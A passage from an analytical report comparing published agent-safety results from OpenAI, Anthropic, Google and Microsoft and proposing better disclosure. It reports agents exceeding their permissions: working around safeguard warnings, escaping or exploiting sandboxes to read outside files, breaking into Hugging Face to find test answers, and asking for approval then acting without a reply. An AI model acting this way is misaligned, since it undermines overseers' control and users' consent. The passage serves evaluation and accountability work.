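The table collects the most relevant published results for each developer. "None" means that the developer doesn't appear to have published a figure.

| Developer | Confirmation recall | Unnecessary confirmations | Unsafe actions | Stopping | Honeypots | Sample size | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93–94% (GPT-5.6, probably recall) | 17.6 per 100,000 chat replies (GPT-5.4); none for computer use | 3.0% in workplace tests (GPT-6 Astra) | Tried to bypass 0% of Auto-review blocks, worked around 19% of warnings (GPT-6 Astra) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) | Not given for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scores shown | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
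| Anthropic | None | None | 0.8% in destructive-action test (Mythos Preview) | Worked around safeguards in under 0.01% of completions (Mythos 5.1) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | More than 1,800 honeypot scenarios | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design, Gray Swan |
| Google | None | None | None | None | None | None | Browserbase (task completion), Gray Swan (prompt injection) |
| Microsoft | Stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks (Fara-7B) | None | 4 of 13 tasks with traps (Fara-7B) | None | None | 23 and 13 tasks | Browserbase (task completion) |

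Ranking the rows would be a mistake because no row describes just one product. OpenAI's row combines three generations of models, and Anthropic's combines three models released over about seven months.

Similar numbers can also reflect very different behavior. GPT-6 Astra's 3.0% and Mythos 5.2's 3.1% come from different kinds of tests. Every one of OpenAI's workplace tasks could be completed safely, while Anthropic's agents could solve most of their scenarios only by escaping the sandbox.

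The denominators differ too. Anthropic's rate of under 0.01% is a share of single responses in actual use, whereas OpenAI's 19% is a share of runs that begin just after a warning. Most responses involve no restriction, so Anthropic's rate would be tiny even if its model bypassed half of the restrictions it met.

Microsoft's result is closest to confirmation recall, but it doesn't fit that column exactly because Fara-7B ends its run instead of asking. Outsiders have almost nothing to judge Google's agents by, so its empty row is not evidence that the agents are unsafe.

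Developers still claim that their models are more aligned than their competitors' models. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers." Three months later, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model in the world. Neither company has published a shared test of confirmations or honeypots that could settle which model is more aligned.

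The closest thing to a shared test is Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, which used 1,810 attacks against GPT-6 Astra and 1,804 against Fable 5.1. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. Astra had safeguards switched on and Fable 5.1 ran without its injection-specific ones, which should have helped Astra, so Fable 5.1 is probably better at resisting this kind of attack. However, the two sets of attacks may not match exactly. Comparisons like this are possible because an outside company wrote the test and ran it on both models.

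### Most agents disclose even less

Although their cards have gaps, these companies publish more than most. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index found internal safety results for only five of its 30 agents. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Staufer and colleagues recorded eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, evaluations and known incidents, for each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Tools for building business agents were the least documented, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. For 23 of the agents, they found no information about outside testing.

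The Index also asked the companies to correct their entries within four weeks. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some entries may therefore be empty because the Index missed documents, though the companies had a chance to point them out.

However, an entry can be filled without showing how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, yet Anthropic has published no confirmation recall for it. The Index's entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent lists outside testing by SecureBio, but that testing covered biological risks, not whether the agent asks before it buys something.

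The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, found that transparency about the underlying models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. The Index predates the 2026 cards, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved since.

### Independent tests of confirmations

No outside group appears to have published a confirmation recall figure for a released agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Index draws on documents and some hands-on use of demos, but it didn't test how the agents behaved. The available evidence comes from individual incidents and from studies of related behavior.

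The incidents neither confirm nor contradict the system cards. Operator's purchase of eggs is consistent with a recall of 92%, and OpenAI had never published a success rate for the watch mode that failed in Willison's test.

In both the studies and the system cards, instructions changed how agents behaved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a sentence about consent stopped Claude Code from overstepping. OpenAI's confirmation policy had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

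*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested agents on deliberately incomplete requests, and the agents violated limits far more often than any model in OpenAI's workplace table. Users often leave out details, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results don't show how often agents ask for clarification when this happens.

UK AISI's simulation comes closest to testing confirmation. In it, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without a real answer, a failure that recall can't detect.

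Outside testers often have limited time and test models that differ from the released ones. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that, according to thezvi, was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi's impression from METR's report is that METR doesn't get to run many tests. Outside testers can still find things the developer missed. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

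Outside researchers could run a basic test of confirmations without the developer's cooperation. They could set up a mock shop and some email accounts, give a released agent several hundred errands, and count how often it asked before paying or sending an email. This would test the whole product, which is what customers care about. But the researchers couldn't separate the model's behavior from the effect of its safeguards, and the developer might update either one during the test.

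### Why developers withhold details

One reason not to publish a complete confirmation policy is that it would show attackers which actions the agent takes without asking. This argument has some merit, but secrecy offers limited protection, since Rehberger obtained Operator's instructions soon after its launch. Knowing the rules may not help an attacker much either, since OpenAI's simulated attacker had the confirmation policy for dots and still failed to mislead them.

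A stronger reason is that publishing a test can ruin it. Published tasks end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without being any safer. Agents may even look for the answers themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, California lets developers redact the reports it requires, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. But California doesn't require developers to report confirmation results, so they can leave them out without justifying the omission.

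None of these reasons explains why a system card would omit task counts, confidence intervals or grading errors. OpenAI reported that it tested Operator on 607 tasks, and publishing that number doesn't make the tasks easier to attack. Developers may regard such details as clutter in documents that already run to well over a hundred pages, or they may prefer not to show how small some tests are.

Some results are missing altogether. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results. Anthropic's card was far longer, at 150 pages, but thezvi found several cases of the same omission there.

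### What would help

Developers could most easily improve their reports by publishing the number of different tasks, runs per task and failures behind every rate. OpenAI did part of this in some of its tests of dots. These counts would let readers calculate the uncertainty themselves, but they wouldn't show whether the tasks resembled anything a customer does.

Sample tasks would help readers judge a test if the developer chose them at random. A reader can't tell whether the two straightforward examples of confirmations in the Operator card are typical of the test. A developer could publish 20 randomly chosen tasks from each test and then stop using them, which would reveal little of the test. Microsoft went further and published all 23 of its tasks. That lets anyone repeat the test on Fara-7B, but it makes the test less trustworthy for future models that may have trained on the tasks.

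To measure grading errors, a developer could have people regrade a random sample of runs. They would need to check passes as well as failures, particularly in honeypot tests, where the main worry is a violation that the grader missed. If people checked 300 passes and found no mistakes, the share of wrong passes would probably be below 1%. Regrading would reveal whether a grader fails to recognize a polite request for approval, but it would not detect misbehavior that leaves no trace in the record.

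If a developer kept a test set unchanged from one model to the next, readers could follow progress over several years. But models eventually score close to 100%, and the longer a developer uses a test, the more likely it is to tune its training to that test, even unintentionally. A compromise is to keep part of the test fixed and private, replace the rest regularly, and test at least one model on both the old and new versions whenever the test changes. OpenAI came close to doing this with its September revisions.

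Bug bounties could bring in more testers. Anthropic ran a one-week live bounty for prompt injection with Opus 4.8, and a company could also pay people to find purchases that an agent makes without asking. A bounty doesn't measure how often an agent fails, because nobody counts the attempts that found nothing, but it would test the agent in situations the developer hadn't thought of.

Auditor access is the only one of these remedies that addresses secrecy directly. An auditor could read the full set of tasks, compare them with the training data, check the grading and rerun the test on the released product, then publish the conclusions without revealing the tasks. But three days with an early version isn't enough for that work, and an auditor who needs the developer's permission to publish, or its funding to operate, is in a weak position to report bad results.

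Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. If a rule required only a score, developers could easily satisfy it by using an undemanding test. The rule would also have to specify, at least, which actions need approval, and require developers to report both how often the agent asks for approval unnecessarily and how often it fails to ask when it should.
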